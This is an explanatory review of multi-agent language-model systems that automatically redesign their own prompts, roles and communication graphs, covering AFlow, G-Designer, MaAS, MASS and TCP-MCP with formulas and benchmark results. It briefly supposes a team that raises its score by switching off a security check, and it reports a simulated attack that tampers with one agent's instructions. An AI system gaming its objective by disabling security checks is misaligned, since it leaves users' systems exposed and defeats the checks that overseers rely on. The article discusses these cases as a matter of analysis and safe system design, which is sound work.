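# Multi-agent AI systems that redesign their own roles, communication and structure

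## What a self-redesigning team of agents is

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, each running on a large language model, that divide a task among themselves and exchange messages until they reach a result. In most such systems, a person decides beforehand which programs take part, what instructions each one gets and which others it can message. A self-redesigning system makes some of these decisions automatically. It tries a different arrangement, scores the outcome and keeps the new arrangement if the score goes up. Researchers mostly call this "self-evolution". They also use that word for retraining the underlying model, which is different because it can leave the team's arrangement unchanged.

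### A team of three agents

A team that repairs faulty computer programs might have a planner, a coder and a checker. The planner reads the bug report and writes a list of steps, the coder follows the steps to produce a patch, and the checker runs the tests and reports what failed. Each is an agent, which is a language model with instructions, and often with tools and a memory, that can carry out a task in steps. All three may run on the same underlying model, called the backbone model. Their jobs in the team are called roles, and a role is usually defined by the prompt, the text instructions that the agent receives. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a very similar trio (manager, worker and critic) as their example of how such teams assign roles.

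The topology specifies which agents exist and which agents each one sends messages to. Here the planner sends messages to the coder, the coder to the checker, and the checker back to the coder. The workflow is the whole procedure: the agents, their prompts, the topology and the order of steps.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The team could add a new agent, such as a second coder that writes a rival patch. It could give the checker a new role by having it write tests as well as run them, or keep its role and sharpen its prompt from "look for errors" to "run the tests and quote the first failure". It could change the topology by adding a link from the checker to the planner. Without that link, the planner gets no reports of failures, so a bad plan stays in place however many patches the coder tries. The team could also change the order of the workflow by having the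 checker write its tests before the coder begins.

*MANTA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes edits like these without human intervention. When a lone agent gave a low-confidence answer to a mathematics problem, the system added a critic. When three agents on a planning task agreed while issues were still open, it kept all three and added the missing link between worker and verifier. When agents working in parallel attempted the same change to shared data, it put them in a chain so that the change happened once.

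### From a frozen model to a changing team

The standard map of the field comes from Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*, who divide the development of language-model systems into four stages:

- Model offline pretraining: developers train a model on a fixed body of data and deploy it frozen.
- Model online adaptation: developers go on updating the model after deployment, for example with human ratings.
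- Multi-agent orchestration: several agents cooperate by exchanging messages, and the model's parameters stay as they are.
- Multi-agent self-evolving (MASE): a population of agents keeps refining its own prompts, memory, use of tools and pattern of interaction in response to feedback.

The last stage builds on orchestration by letting a team's results change how it is organised. In an orchestrated team, the coder may revise a patch five times, but the same planner, coder and checker will handle the next bug report, with the same prompts and the same links between them. A self-evolving team can use what happened on one report to change those agents, prompts or links before the next.

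Fang and colleagues define self-evolving agents as autonomous systems that "continuously and systematically optimise their internal components through interaction with environments". The purpose is to adapt to changing tasks and resources while preserving safety and improving performance. The requirement to optimise continuously is the hardest part of this definition to meet.

### The loop and its objective

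In the survey's account, redesign is a loop with four parts. The system inputs define the problem. For the example team, these are a job description ("repair faulty Python programs") and, say, 100 old bug reports with tests. The agent system is the team itself. The environment is whatever the team acts on and gets its scores from, here the code interpreter and the tests. Where there is no correct answer to compare against, another language model often does the scoring. The optimiser is the procedure that uses the scores to change the team, which then goes back to work. The loop stops when the score passes a preset threshold or levels off.

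Fang and colleagues write the optimiser's goal as

$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A \in S} O(A; I)$$

$I$ stands for the inputs, which are the job description and the 100 reports. $A$ is one complete version of the team, and the search space $S$ is the set of all versions the optimiser may consider. $O(A; I)$ is the evaluation function (not the optimiser, despite the letter). It takes a team and the inputs and returns a single number, such as 0.62 for a team that repairs 62 of the 100 bugs. "Arg max" gives the item with the highest value, not the value itself, so $A^{*}$ is the best-scoring team in $S$.

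The search space grows quickly. Suppose the three roles stay fixed, each agent has five candidate prompts, and each of the six possible one-way links between agents is either on or off. That already gives 5³ × 2⁶ = 8,000 possible teams, and scoring them all on 100 bug reports would take 800,000 repair attempts. An optimiser therefore also needs a search algorithm, which the survey calls $H$, to find a good team by testing only a small fraction of them.

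People still choose which teams $S$ includes and what $O$ counts before the formula is applied. A team outside $S$ cannot be selected, however good it is. If $O$ counts only repaired bugs, a team that repairs one more bug by switching off a security check gets the higher score.

The formula also has no clock in it: it asks for one best team for one set of inputs. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, use an objective that fits a long-lived system better:

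$$\max_{f} \sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi_j, T_j), \qquad \Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

Here $T_j$ is the bug report that arrives at step $j$, $\Pi_j$ is the team at that step, and $U$ is the team's score on that report. The rule $f$ takes the team, the record of its work $\tau_j$ and the feedback $r_j$, and returns the next team. The designer now looks for a rule instead of a team. A month of bad teams before a good one lowers this sum but carries no penalty in the formula of Fang and colleagues.

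### When the redesign happens

Redesign can take place at four different times, and papers use "self-evolving" for all of them.

Redesign can happen once, before deployment. The optimiser works through sample bug reports and picks the best team it finds, which then runs unchanged. AFlow, which searches over workflows written as code, works this way. Redesign can also happen for each question, as in G-Designer and MaAS, where a trained generator composes a team to suit the question. It might use one agent for a spelling mistake in a menu and four for a fault that appears only under heavy load. Finally, redesign can happen during a task, as in MANTA, when the record of the team's work shows signs of trouble.

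Redesign can also accumulate over the system's life. Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026) built a system that works this way, ToCoMAS, in *Topological Coherence for Self-evolving Multi-agent Systems*. It first attempts each task with its current organisation, and the score from that attempt is the one reported. It then uses feedback from the attempt to propose one structural change, which it tries on the same task. If the new structure passes a set of consistency checks and scores better than the old one, later tasks start from it. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) presents another such system, Meta-Team, which reflects on each finished task and rewrites the agents' behaviour and the team's coordination rules, again without changing the backbone model.

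Only cumulative redesign meets Fang and colleagues' definition. A search before deployment stops when the team starts work. A generator that builds a team for each question adapts, but it uses nothing from earlier teams. A repair made during a task is lost when the task ends unless the system stores something from it. Gao and colleagues state the same requirement more explicitly, saying that an update must have a persistent effect on how the system acts. MANTA partly meets this requirement, because it does not keep the repaired structure after a run but does carry over a written "playbook" of lessons about team structure to later runs.

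Neither survey applies its definition strictly. Gao and colleagues set no hard threshold and instead describe a range from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution". Fang and colleagues include AFlow, G-Designer and MaAS in their review of self-evolving systems. It is therefore worth checking what each system keeps of its redesign after the task ends.

### Distance from the full vision

In August 2025 Fang and colleagues wrote that current systems were "still far from" safe, robust and open-ended self-evolution. Gao and colleagues likewise describe evolution without human intervention as an aspiration rather than the norm. This is still true of published systems in late 2026, though the gap has narrowed.

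Some teams' redesigns now persist, and there is some evidence that this helps. On WorkBench, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, Zhao and colleagues report 71.2% success for ToCoMAS with a fixed structure and 77.7% when the structure could evolve. The best competing method reached 62.2%, so the hand-designed architecture accounts for 9 points of the lead and evolution for 6.5. On CoMemBench, a harder test of long workflows with handoffs between agents, the evolving team completed 14.3% of the workflows. Huang and colleagues report a smaller gain from MANTA's playbook. On 120 tasks, the full system solved 86 (71.7%), against 81 (67.5%) when the playbook could not update, a difference that could be due to chance.

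Self-redesign is not yet fully open-ended. Qi, Ma and colleagues wrote in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (May 2026) that existing systems adjust only within a limited, human-designed scope and cannot evolve their structure from scratch. Systems from the following summer loosen this limit but do not remove it. MANTA allows one revision per run, with at most three operations and ten agents, and builds its teams from five basic patterns, such as the star and the chain. ToCoMAS receives a ready-made graph of subtasks and decides how to divide them among agents. Both have run only on benchmarks, where mistakes harm nobody.

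### Three laws and the problems under them

Fang and colleagues also propose three laws for self-evolving agents, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Each law is subject to the ones before it. Endure requires a system to stay safe and stable during any modification. Excel requires it to preserve or improve its performance on existing tasks. Evolve requires it to optimise its own components as tasks, environments or resources change.

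The order matters because Evolve applies only to changes that Endure and Excel allow. If the optimiser proposes letting the coder install any software it finds online, and this would expose the machine to attack, Endure rules the change out even if it raises the score. If a new checker prompt catches more database faults but misses display faults that the old prompt caught, Excel rules it out. A single score $O$ has no such ranking, so a designer has to add one, either by keeping unsafe teams out of $S$ or by placing a separate test between the optimiser and deployment. Fang and colleagues want safety checks at every step, from a prompt edit to a new topology, and observe that most current evaluations test a system at only one moment.

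The survey groups its open problems by law, and four of them bear directly on team design. Two fall under Endure. The first is the security-check problem above, that most optimisation pipelines put task scores ahead of safety. The second is that reward signals are unstable, because the learned models that score intermediate steps are trained on little data with noisy labels. Figures from Huang and colleagues give an idea of the noise in a related signal. MANTA's auditor is a language model that checks the team's work for signs of trouble without access to the right answer. Over 450 runs, it missed 42 of the 117 that ended in a wrong answer and flagged 125 that ended in a right one.

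The other two, trade-offs and transfer, come under Excel. Optimising a large team can improve its results, but it takes computation and time and makes the team less stable, and nobody has settled how to balance these. MANTA used about three and a half times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as a single agent, and that was the fewest of any multi-agent system in its comparison. Prompts and topologies tuned for one backbone model often work poorly on another with different reasoning ability, so a routine model upgrade can undo the benefit of the search. Transfer between kinds of task can fail too. When Huang and colleagues moved designs from MASS, a method that tunes prompts and topology together, between a planning benchmark and WorkBench, success fell to zero in both directions. A score of exactly zero suggests that the prompts had been fitted to the old task's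 format, which is a more basic failure than a badly chosen structure.

Changing prompts and topology together is hard in its own right because neither can make up for flaws in the other. Fang and colleagues discuss this in their review of methods but do not list it as a separate challenge.

Fang and colleagues call the three laws practical design constraints, but the laws are still aims, because the survey offers no method that guarantees them. Among the methods it reviews, MermaidFlow comes closest. It searches only team structures that pass an automatic check, but a valid structure can still contain agents that do harm. For the remaining safeguards, the researchers call for tools that don't yet exist, including audits that follow a system as it changes and sandboxes that are provably safe.

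## Searching for a better team structure: AFlow, G-Designer and MaAS

AFlow, G-Designer and MaAS differ in what their searches produce. AFlow (October 2024) produces one workflow for a whole class of tasks, such as all bug reports. G-Designer (October 2024) keeps the agents as they are and designs a new communication graph for each task. MaAS (February 2025) learns a probability distribution over teams and samples a team from it for each task. The tests of all three mainly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so the results show what redesign added to the models of that time.

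AFlow, G-Designer and MaAS build on two slightly older systems, GPTSwarm and ADAS. GPTSwarm represents a team as a graph and uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to decide which links to keep. In ADAS, a language model reads every earlier attempt and its score, then writes a whole new workflow as program code.

### AFlow: one workflow for a class of tasks

AFlow also writes its workflows as code, because code can express loops and conditions, which a plain graph handles badly (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024, *AFLOW*). For example, the best workflow it found for short Python exercises generates three solutions, picks one, tests it and asks for a repair only if the test fails.

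The optimiser may change the prompts and the code, but the backbone model, the output format and the temperature (how random the model's answers are) stay fixed. It can also call operators, which are ready-made building blocks for workflows. "Ensemble" picks the most consistent of several answers, "Programmer" writes and runs Python code, "Review" criticises an answer, and "Revise" rewrites it. "Custom" lets the optimiser write its own prompt. AFlow can do without most of these operators. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reached 93.1% with only Custom and 93.5% with the full set. In the Custom-only run, it built its own version of Ensemble.

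AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is an edit that turns one workflow into another. Before the search starts, AFlow sets aside a fifth of the benchmark for validation, runs a blank template on it five times and keeps the questions on which the score varies most. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong would be little help in comparing workflows.

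Each round begins with selection. AFlow picks a parent from a short list of the best workflows so far plus the blank template, which lets the search start afresh at any time. The chance of picking workflow $i$ is

$$P_i = \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates, $s_i$ is the score of workflow $i$ and $s_{\max}$ is the best score. With λ = 0.2, the formula shares out 20% of the probability equally and 80% according to score. The value α = 0.4 sets how strongly the score counts.

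Suppose three workflows score 60, 58 and 50 percent. The exponential terms are 1, 0.449 and 0.018, so the score-based shares are 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. Multiplying these by 0.8 and adding the equal share of 0.067 gives selection chances of about 0.61, 0.31 and 0.08. Almost all of the weakest workflow's chance comes from the equal share. If the scores were written as fractions (0.60, 0.58 and 0.50), each workflow would have about one chance in three. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix swaps the two constants, which would make the chances more even, at 0.47, 0.36 and 0.18.

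In the next step, expansion, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original experiments) acts as the optimiser. It reads the parent workflow, the edits that earlier rounds tried on it, whether each one helped, and logs of questions that the workflow got wrong. It then makes a single edit. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the scores. It records the edit and the result with the parent, so that the optimiser has them if the search returns there. The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if the top workflows stop changing.

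Zhang and colleagues published the search tree for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The blank template scored 48.7% on the validation questions. Adding Programmer raised this to 52.4%, then adding Ensemble raised it to 52.8%, and adding a detailed step-by-step solution raised it to 55.1%, the best score of the run. The tree also shows that the process is noisy. The optimiser proposed the Ensemble edit three times for the same parent, in the same words, and the resulting workflows scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. The validation set held at most about 123 questions, so the 0.4-point gain attributed to Ensemble amounted to less than half a question.

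The final test used six benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini running every workflow. HotpotQA and DROP cover reading and question answering, HumanEval and MBPP cover writing short Python programs, and GSM8K and MATH cover mathematics. In the table, self-consistency means asking one model the same question five times and taking the majority answer. All figures are percentages.

| Method | HotpotQA | DROP | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
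|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 68.1 | 68.3 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 72.8 |
| Self-consistency | 68.9 | 78.8 | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 76.0 |
| ADAS | 64.5 | 76.6 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 67.2 |
| AFlow | 73.5 | 80.6 | 94.7 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 80.3 |

Zhang and colleagues report average relative gains of 5.7% (4.3 percentage points) over self-consistency, the best hand-designed method, and 19.5% (13.1 points) over ADAS. The comparison with ADAS is less informative because ADAS did worse than a single direct call on average and on five of the six benchmarks.

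*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one AFlow search with the recommended 20 rounds and five validation runs per workflow. The finished workflow can be cheap to use. On the HumanEval test questions, AFlow's workflow cost 5 cents in total, compared with 18 cents for self-consistency. At that saving per question, a $44 search would take about 45,000 questions to recover its cost, so the main reason to run a search is accuracy.

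Researchers still use AFlow, and smaller test sets make it cheaper. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) launched 1,740 AFlow searches on logic puzzles, with GPT-5.4 as the optimiser and 20 puzzles per evaluation. Running the workflows cost about $2.56 per search. AFlow normally discards every workflow except the best, but Cadet and colleagues kept them all and looked for patterns. In searches held back for testing, workflows in which agents took turns adding to a shared document outscored those without one by a median of 13.5 points across puzzles. Workflows that began with independent solvers and a single merging step scored 4.5 points lower than the rest. These are correlations among the workflows the optimiser happened to try, but they suggest that a single search discards useful information.

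### G-Designer: a new graph for each question

*G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) redesigns only the links between agents and keeps the agents themselves fixed. The paper starts from a comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. On high-school biology, a simple chain of four agents did about as well as GPTSwarm while using 500 tokens instead of 7,800. On college mathematics, GPTSwarm was 8.75% better. Using one topology for every question would therefore waste tokens on the easy ones or lose accuracy on the hard ones.

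In the construct stage, a small text encoder turns each agent's description (model, role and tools) into a list of 384 numbers. It does the same with the question, which joins the graph as an extra "task node" linked to and from every agent so that it can influence the design. The system also needs a starting topology, which in the experiments was a chain. For the bug-repair team, the chain would run from planner to coder to checker. The starting topology acts as a prior, a sensible first guess that pulls the final design towards it.

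The design stage uses a graph auto-encoder, a neural network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours, including the task node, and compresses the result into a shorter list. For each ordered pair of agents, the decoder uses their lists and the task node's to compute a score $w$ for the link from the first agent to the second. The link appears with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, so a link from checker to planner appears with probability 0.88 if it scores 2 and 0.12 if it scores −2. On a bug that needs a new plan, a well-trained network would give that link a high score.

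Random draws with these probabilities produce a sketch of the graph, $S$, which is often too dense. A refinement step replaces it with the graph $\tilde{S}$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S-\tilde{S}\rVert_F^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A-\tilde{S}\rVert_F^2+\zeta\lVert\tilde{S}\rVert_*$$

Here $A$ is the starting topology and ζ is 0.1. The first term penalises distance from the sketch, the second penalises distance from the starting chain, and the last penalises complicated patterns of links. Zhang and colleagues say this last term makes the graph sparse, although strictly it favours regular patterns over irregular ones, which is not quite the same as favouring few links.

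In the optimise stage, the agents discuss the question for three rounds along the chosen links, and a summariser gives the answer. The researchers trained the network by sampling ten graphs and making those that led to good answers more likely, because ordinary neural-network training cannot pass corrections back through calls to a commercial language model. They trained on only 40 or 80 questions and then froze the network.

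With five GPT-4 agents, G-Designer averaged 89.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 82.9% for a chain, 86.6% for a graph with every possible link and 87.3% for GPTSwarm. It came first on five of the six, but some of its leads were tiny. On MMLU it scored 84.5% to GPTSwarm's 84.0%, a difference of less than one question on a 153-question test.

How many tokens G-Designer saves depends heavily on the comparison. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of up to 95.33%, on HumanEval. With 20 agents on MMLU, G-Designer used 6% of GPTSwarm's prompt tokens. With five agents on GSM8K, it used a twentieth of GPTSwarm's tokens for training but only about 2% fewer for answering the test questions. The case studies show how it can save tokens. When the task was to write a function that returns the length of a string, G-Designer left out three of the five agents and kept a single link, from the algorithm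 designer to the programmer.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated an attack on G-Designer by tampering with the instructions of one of its five agents. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.2% on MMLU and from 95.0% to 92.5% on GSM8K. Some other designs lost up to 11 points on MMLU, though GPTSwarm lost only 0.3, the same as G-Designer. The researchers attribute G-Designer's small losses to the encoder picking up the malicious description and the decoder cutting that agent's links. The GSM8K results offer some support for this, because removing the encoder increased the loss from 2.5 points to 5.4. The MMLU results are too noisy to add much, since a version without the task node scored slightly higher under attack than when it wasn't attacked.

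### MaAS: a distribution over teams

Guibin Zhang, who led the work on G-Designer, also led MaAS (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*). MaAS builds teams from operators instead of a fixed set of agents. The operators include step-by-step reasoning, self-consistency, debate between several agents, self-refinement, test-writing and ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool use. A team has up to four layers, each with one or more operators, and each layer has its own probabilities for which operators appear in it. The researchers call the whole structure a "supernet" because it contains every team that MaAS could draw.

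A small neural network, the controller, reads the question and the operators already chosen, and scores the candidates for the next layer. MaAS adds operators from the top of the ranking until their scores add up to more than 0.3. An operator that scores 0.4 gets the layer to itself, while two that score 0.2 and 0.15 both go in. The probability of drawing team $G$ for question $q$ is the product over its layers:

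$$P(G \mid q)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\pi_\ell(V_\ell \mid q, V_1,\dots,V_{\ell-1})$$

where $V_\ell$ is the set of operators in layer $\ell$. One of the operators is "early exit", which ends the team at that point. For two easy questions that the researchers show, the controller chose it at the second layer with probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47. Harder questions got more layers.

Training changes both the distribution and the operators. To update the distribution, MaAS draws four teams for a question, runs them all and gives team $k$ the weight

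$$m_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i}-\lambda\,\frac{C_k}{\sum_i C_i}$$

The first fraction is the team's share of the success, where $p_k$ is its probability of producing the right answer. The second is its share of the cost, where $C_k$ is the team's cost. Here λ sets the size of the penalty for cost. It is between 0.001 and 0.01 and is unrelated to the λ in AFlow. The update moves probability towards teams with higher weights.

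Suppose MaAS draws two teams for a bug report and both repair the bug, one for 1 cent and the other for 3 cents. Each team's share of the success is 0.5, and their cost shares are 0.25 and 0.75. With λ = 0.01, the weights are 0.4975 and 0.4925, so the cheaper team gains slightly more. If only the expensive team had succeeded, its weight would have been 0.9925 and the cheaper team's −0.0025. Cost therefore acts as a tie-breaker between teams that do equally well. This small effect adds up over training. Without the cost term, MaAS cost about 50% more per question on MATH and was no more accurate.

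This method cannot improve the operators, because their prompts are text and have no numerical gradient. Instead, a language model reads how an operator performed, criticizes it, and proposes changes to its prompt, temperature or internal structure. Zhang and colleagues call this feedback a "textual gradient". Removing it hurt performance more than removing any other component they tested. Accuracy on MATH fell from 51.8% to 48.2%, a loss of 3.6 points out of MaAS's 5.5-point gain over a direct call.

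MaAS is reported to outperform existing multi-agent systems by 0.54–11.82% at 6–45% of their inference cost. The cost range matches the figures for MATH, where answering the test questions cost $0.42 with MaAS, $0.93 with GPTSwarm, $1.66 with AFlow and $6.76 with a five-agent debate. AgentSquare, which searches for single agents, was slightly cheaper than MaAS but about 4 points less accurate.

The comparison with AFlow is less clear than these numbers suggest. The low end of the range comes from MATH, where MaAS scored 51.82% and AFlow 51.28%, a difference of two to three questions out of 486. To keep conditions equal, Zhang and colleagues also made AFlow use GPT-4o-mini as its optimiser instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AFlow's developers reported 56.2% on their selection of MATH problems, with GPT-4o-mini answering the questions. The two papers used different settings, but the gain over a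 direct call was larger in the AFlow paper (7.6 points) than in the MaAS paper (5.5 points).

The evidence for MaAS is stronger on GAIA, a benchmark that mixes web searches, file reading and other tasks for assistants. MaAS scored 20.7% and AFlow scored 8.0%. MaAS was built for this kind of variety, where a single workflow would have to handle every task.

### Choosing between them

| | AFlow | G-Designer | MaAS |
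|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | A fifth of the benchmark | 40 or 80 | A fifth of the benchmark |
| Cost of search or training | $22.50 (MATH) | 0.27 million tokens (GSM8K) | $3.38 (MATH) |
| Cost of answering the test set | $1.66 (MATH) | 8.2 million tokens (GSM8K) | $0.42 (MATH) |
| What stays fixed | Backbone model, temperature, output format | Agents, roles and prompts | Limit of four layers, no loops between operators |

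The dollar figures come from the MaAS experiments, and the token figures from G-Designer's.

AFlow suits a large number of similar tasks. Its search is the most expensive of the three, but it produces a short program that an engineer can read, test and correct by hand. The program can also adapt somewhat to individual questions, since an if-statement can skip the repair step when the first patch passes. MaAS suits varied tasks better because it can answer an easy question with one operator and save the debate for a hard one. However, nobody can inspect the team in advance, because MaAS assembles it only when the question arrives.

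*MoFlow* (2026) points out that a user who wants a different balance between cost and accuracy has to run a new search with AFlow or retrain MaAS.

G-Designer needs the least data and is the natural choice for someone who already has good agents and wants them to communicate better. However, it changes only the links between agents, so it cannot repair a bad prompt. In Cadet and colleagues' puzzle searches, workflows with longer, more specific prompts scored a median of 11.8 points higher than the others, nearly as large a difference as the one for shared documents. Cadet and colleagues don't claim that length itself causes the improvement, and G-Designer cannot test whether it does.

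## Changing roles, prompts and connections together

Most prompt optimisers have the opposite limitation to G-Designer, since they change the prompts but not the links. Running one after the other may not give the benefits of both, because a new link alters what an agent reads and a new prompt alters what the agent does with it. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of workflow optimisation, calls structure and prompts "coupled" for this reason.

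### Why one part at a time can fail

Suppose the bug-repair team can use either of two topologies. The first is a chain from planner to coder to checker, and the second adds a link from the checker back to the planner. The team also has two sets of prompts. The old set instructs the planner to write one complete plan. The new set instructs it to write a short first plan and revise it when the checker reports a failure. The scores below are invented.

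| | Chain | Chain with link back to planner |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 60 | 57 |
| New prompts | 55 | 70 |

If only the prompts change, the planner writes a short plan and never receives the failure report that would lead it to improve the plan. If only the link is added, the planner mistakes the failure report for a second bug and plans a repair for that too. An optimiser that starts at 60 and accepts only improvements rejects each change on its own and never reaches 70.

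Something similar happens in real teams. In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) applied the same prompt optimiser to several topologies. On API-Bank, a test of calling software tools, it raised the score of a chain by 9 points and lowered that of a coordinator with workers by 5. On MATH, it lowered the score of a team of independent voters by 16 points. On average over nine benchmarks, it raised a single agent's score by 4.2 points and changed the scores of the four team topologies by between −0.5 and 2.3 points. On the two benchmarks where Bai and Shi varied team size, the gain fell from 2.4 points with two agents to −2.1 with ten. Individual results are unreliable, though. A fully connected team gained 12 points on the HotpotQA questions in one experiment and lost 2 in another that used free-form messages.

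Testing every combination would avoid the trap, but there are far too many, as with the 8,000 teams counted earlier. Four agents in a fixed order have 6 possible links, which allow 64 graphs, and five candidate prompts per agent allow 625 prompt sets. Together that makes 40,000 designs, or 4 million team runs if each design is tested on 100 questions. Tuning the graph and the prompts separately is tempting because it would take only 64 + 625 = 689 designs.

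### Finding the part that failed

A search could skip most of those designs if it could identify which agent, prompt or link caused a failure. A team's score does not show this, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

Judging each agent on its own work does not solve the problem, because an agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still mislead the next agent (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *MASPO*). For example, a planner might write a clear, complete plan for the wrong file. MASPO therefore uses a language model to judge whether each new prompt improved the agent's own output, the next agents' outputs and the final answer. The first two judgements each count for 40% of the score and the third for 20%. When the agent did better but the team did not, MASPO returns the case to the optimiser as an example to fix.

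An agent's prompt scores also go out of date when other agents change. If the planner gets a new prompt, the coder receives different plans, and earlier tests of the coder's prompts no longer apply. MASPO therefore discards the old scores whenever it returns to an agent. Over six benchmarks, it raised the performance of a chain of agents from 65.3% to 70.4%, while the better of two methods that tuned the agents separately reached 66.6%. MASPO keeps the topology fixed.

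Failure attribution addresses the credit problem after a run has failed. It tries to identify from the run's record the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs. Its own method checks whether each agent correctly used what it received from other agents. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake passed into the final answer. A method that only traces where information came from could wrongly blame the program.

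BLADE had the best averages, naming the right agent in 66.8% of runs and the right step in 57.6%. On one set of runs where researchers had planted the error, it found the right step 80.9% of the time. On natural failures of a hand-built team, it did so only 31.0% of the time, the same as a simple binary search through the record. The lower figure is more relevant to a self-redesigning team, which has to learn from natural failures.

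However, an optimiser may not need to diagnose every run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark behind these natural failures, found that its three methods worked better over many failures than on single ones. In the hand-built systems, all three correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors, which could be enough to decide whose prompt to rewrite first.

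Attribution would not reveal a missing link. In the invented example, it might blame the planner for a bad plan although the planner never received the failure report. The fault may also lie outside the team. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out a faulty test or a broken environment before blaming any agent, and leaving the cause unresolved when the evidence fits several explanations. Even when a diagnosis is correct, existing systems largely lack ways to turn it into a new structure, as Qi and colleagues point out.

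### MASS: prompts, topology, then prompts again

MASS, introduced by Zhou, Wan and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Design* (2025), builds teams from a few kinds of blocks, such as parallel agents that vote, an agent with a critic, or a debate. Because prompts and connections affect each other, MASS alternates between adjusting the two.

In the first stage, MASS tunes the prompt of a single agent and then the prompts inside the smallest version of each block. The links inside a block are already in place when MASS tunes the block's prompts, which avoids part of the problem shown in the table. MASS then measures each block's influence $I_i$, the block's score divided by the single agent's score.

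The second stage searches over topologies. It turns the influences into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{I_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{I_j/t}}$$

The constant $t$ is 0.05, so small differences in influence produce large differences in probability. If debate, voting and reflection have influences of 1.05, 1.03 and 1.00, their probabilities are about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. MASS randomly keeps each block with its assigned probability, joins the kept blocks in a fixed order and tests ten such teams three times each. The third stage jointly tunes the prompts of all the agents in the best team.

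With Gemini 1.5 Pro, MASS averaged 78.8% over eight benchmarks, compared with 70.3% for a debate with standard prompts and 69.7% for ADAS. Going from a tuned single agent to the best tuned block added about 6 points, the topology search added about 3, and the final round of prompt optimization added about 2. These results come from older models, and the size of the gains may differ with current ones.

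The weakness is that MASS chooses the topology only once, using the prompts from the first stage. It can therefore reject a team that needs quite different prompts to do well, and the third stage never reconsiders that team.

### TCP-MCP: one genome for prompts and graph

*TCP-MCP* (Xuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes prompts and links in the same search. It stores each team as a "genome" containing the team's graph and its agents' roles and prompts. The search begins with 16 varied teams and keeps the best 8 of each generation as parents.

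New teams are made by crossover or mutation. Crossover takes a group of connected agents from one team and puts it into another. The agents normally keep their prompts, so a planner and checker that work well together can move as a pair. Mutation adds or removes an agent or a link, or changes a role. When a role changes, a language model writes a new prompt to match. When a team runs, each agent's prompt also identifies the agents that send it messages, so a new link immediately changes the receiving agent's instructions.

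The search has three objectives:

$$F(M)=\big(A(M),\,-C(M),\,-\ln(1+|V|+|E|)\big)$$

$A$ is the accuracy of team $M$, $C$ is its token cost, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are its numbers of agents and links. TCP-MCP uses a single score combining accuracy, cost and complexity to help set up the early search, but treats the three objectives separately when selecting which teams to keep. It searches for a Pareto set, which contains every team for which no other team is at least as good on all objectives and better on at least one. A person or a fixed rule then selects one team from this set.

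In early runs, the search collapsed to teams of one or two agents because they took so few resources to run. Xuan and colleagues then reserved places for more complex teams that were accurate enough. This keeps the search varied, but some large teams survived because of the quota.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, the selected teams beat G-Designer on all three benchmarks: 90.0% against 87.9% on MMLU, 82.7% against 79.3% on the harder MMLU-Pro, and 96.6% against 95.8% on GSM8K. However, they used more tokens. On MMLU, self-consistency scored slightly higher (90.4%) with a seventh of the tokens.

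The most relevant test of the coupling between prompts and topology is a version that tuned the prompts first and the topology second. It scored 2.5 points lower than joint search on MMLU, but only 0.4 lower on MMLU-Pro and 0.3 lower (about four questions) on GSM8K. Joint search helped, but it made little difference on two of the three benchmarks.

The teams also transferred fairly well. A team evolved on MMLU scored 1.5 points lower on MMLU-Pro than the team evolved on MMLU-Pro itself, and the gap in the reverse direction was 1.2 points. Both benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, so this transfer is much easier than the one from planning to office work, where MASS's score fell to zero.

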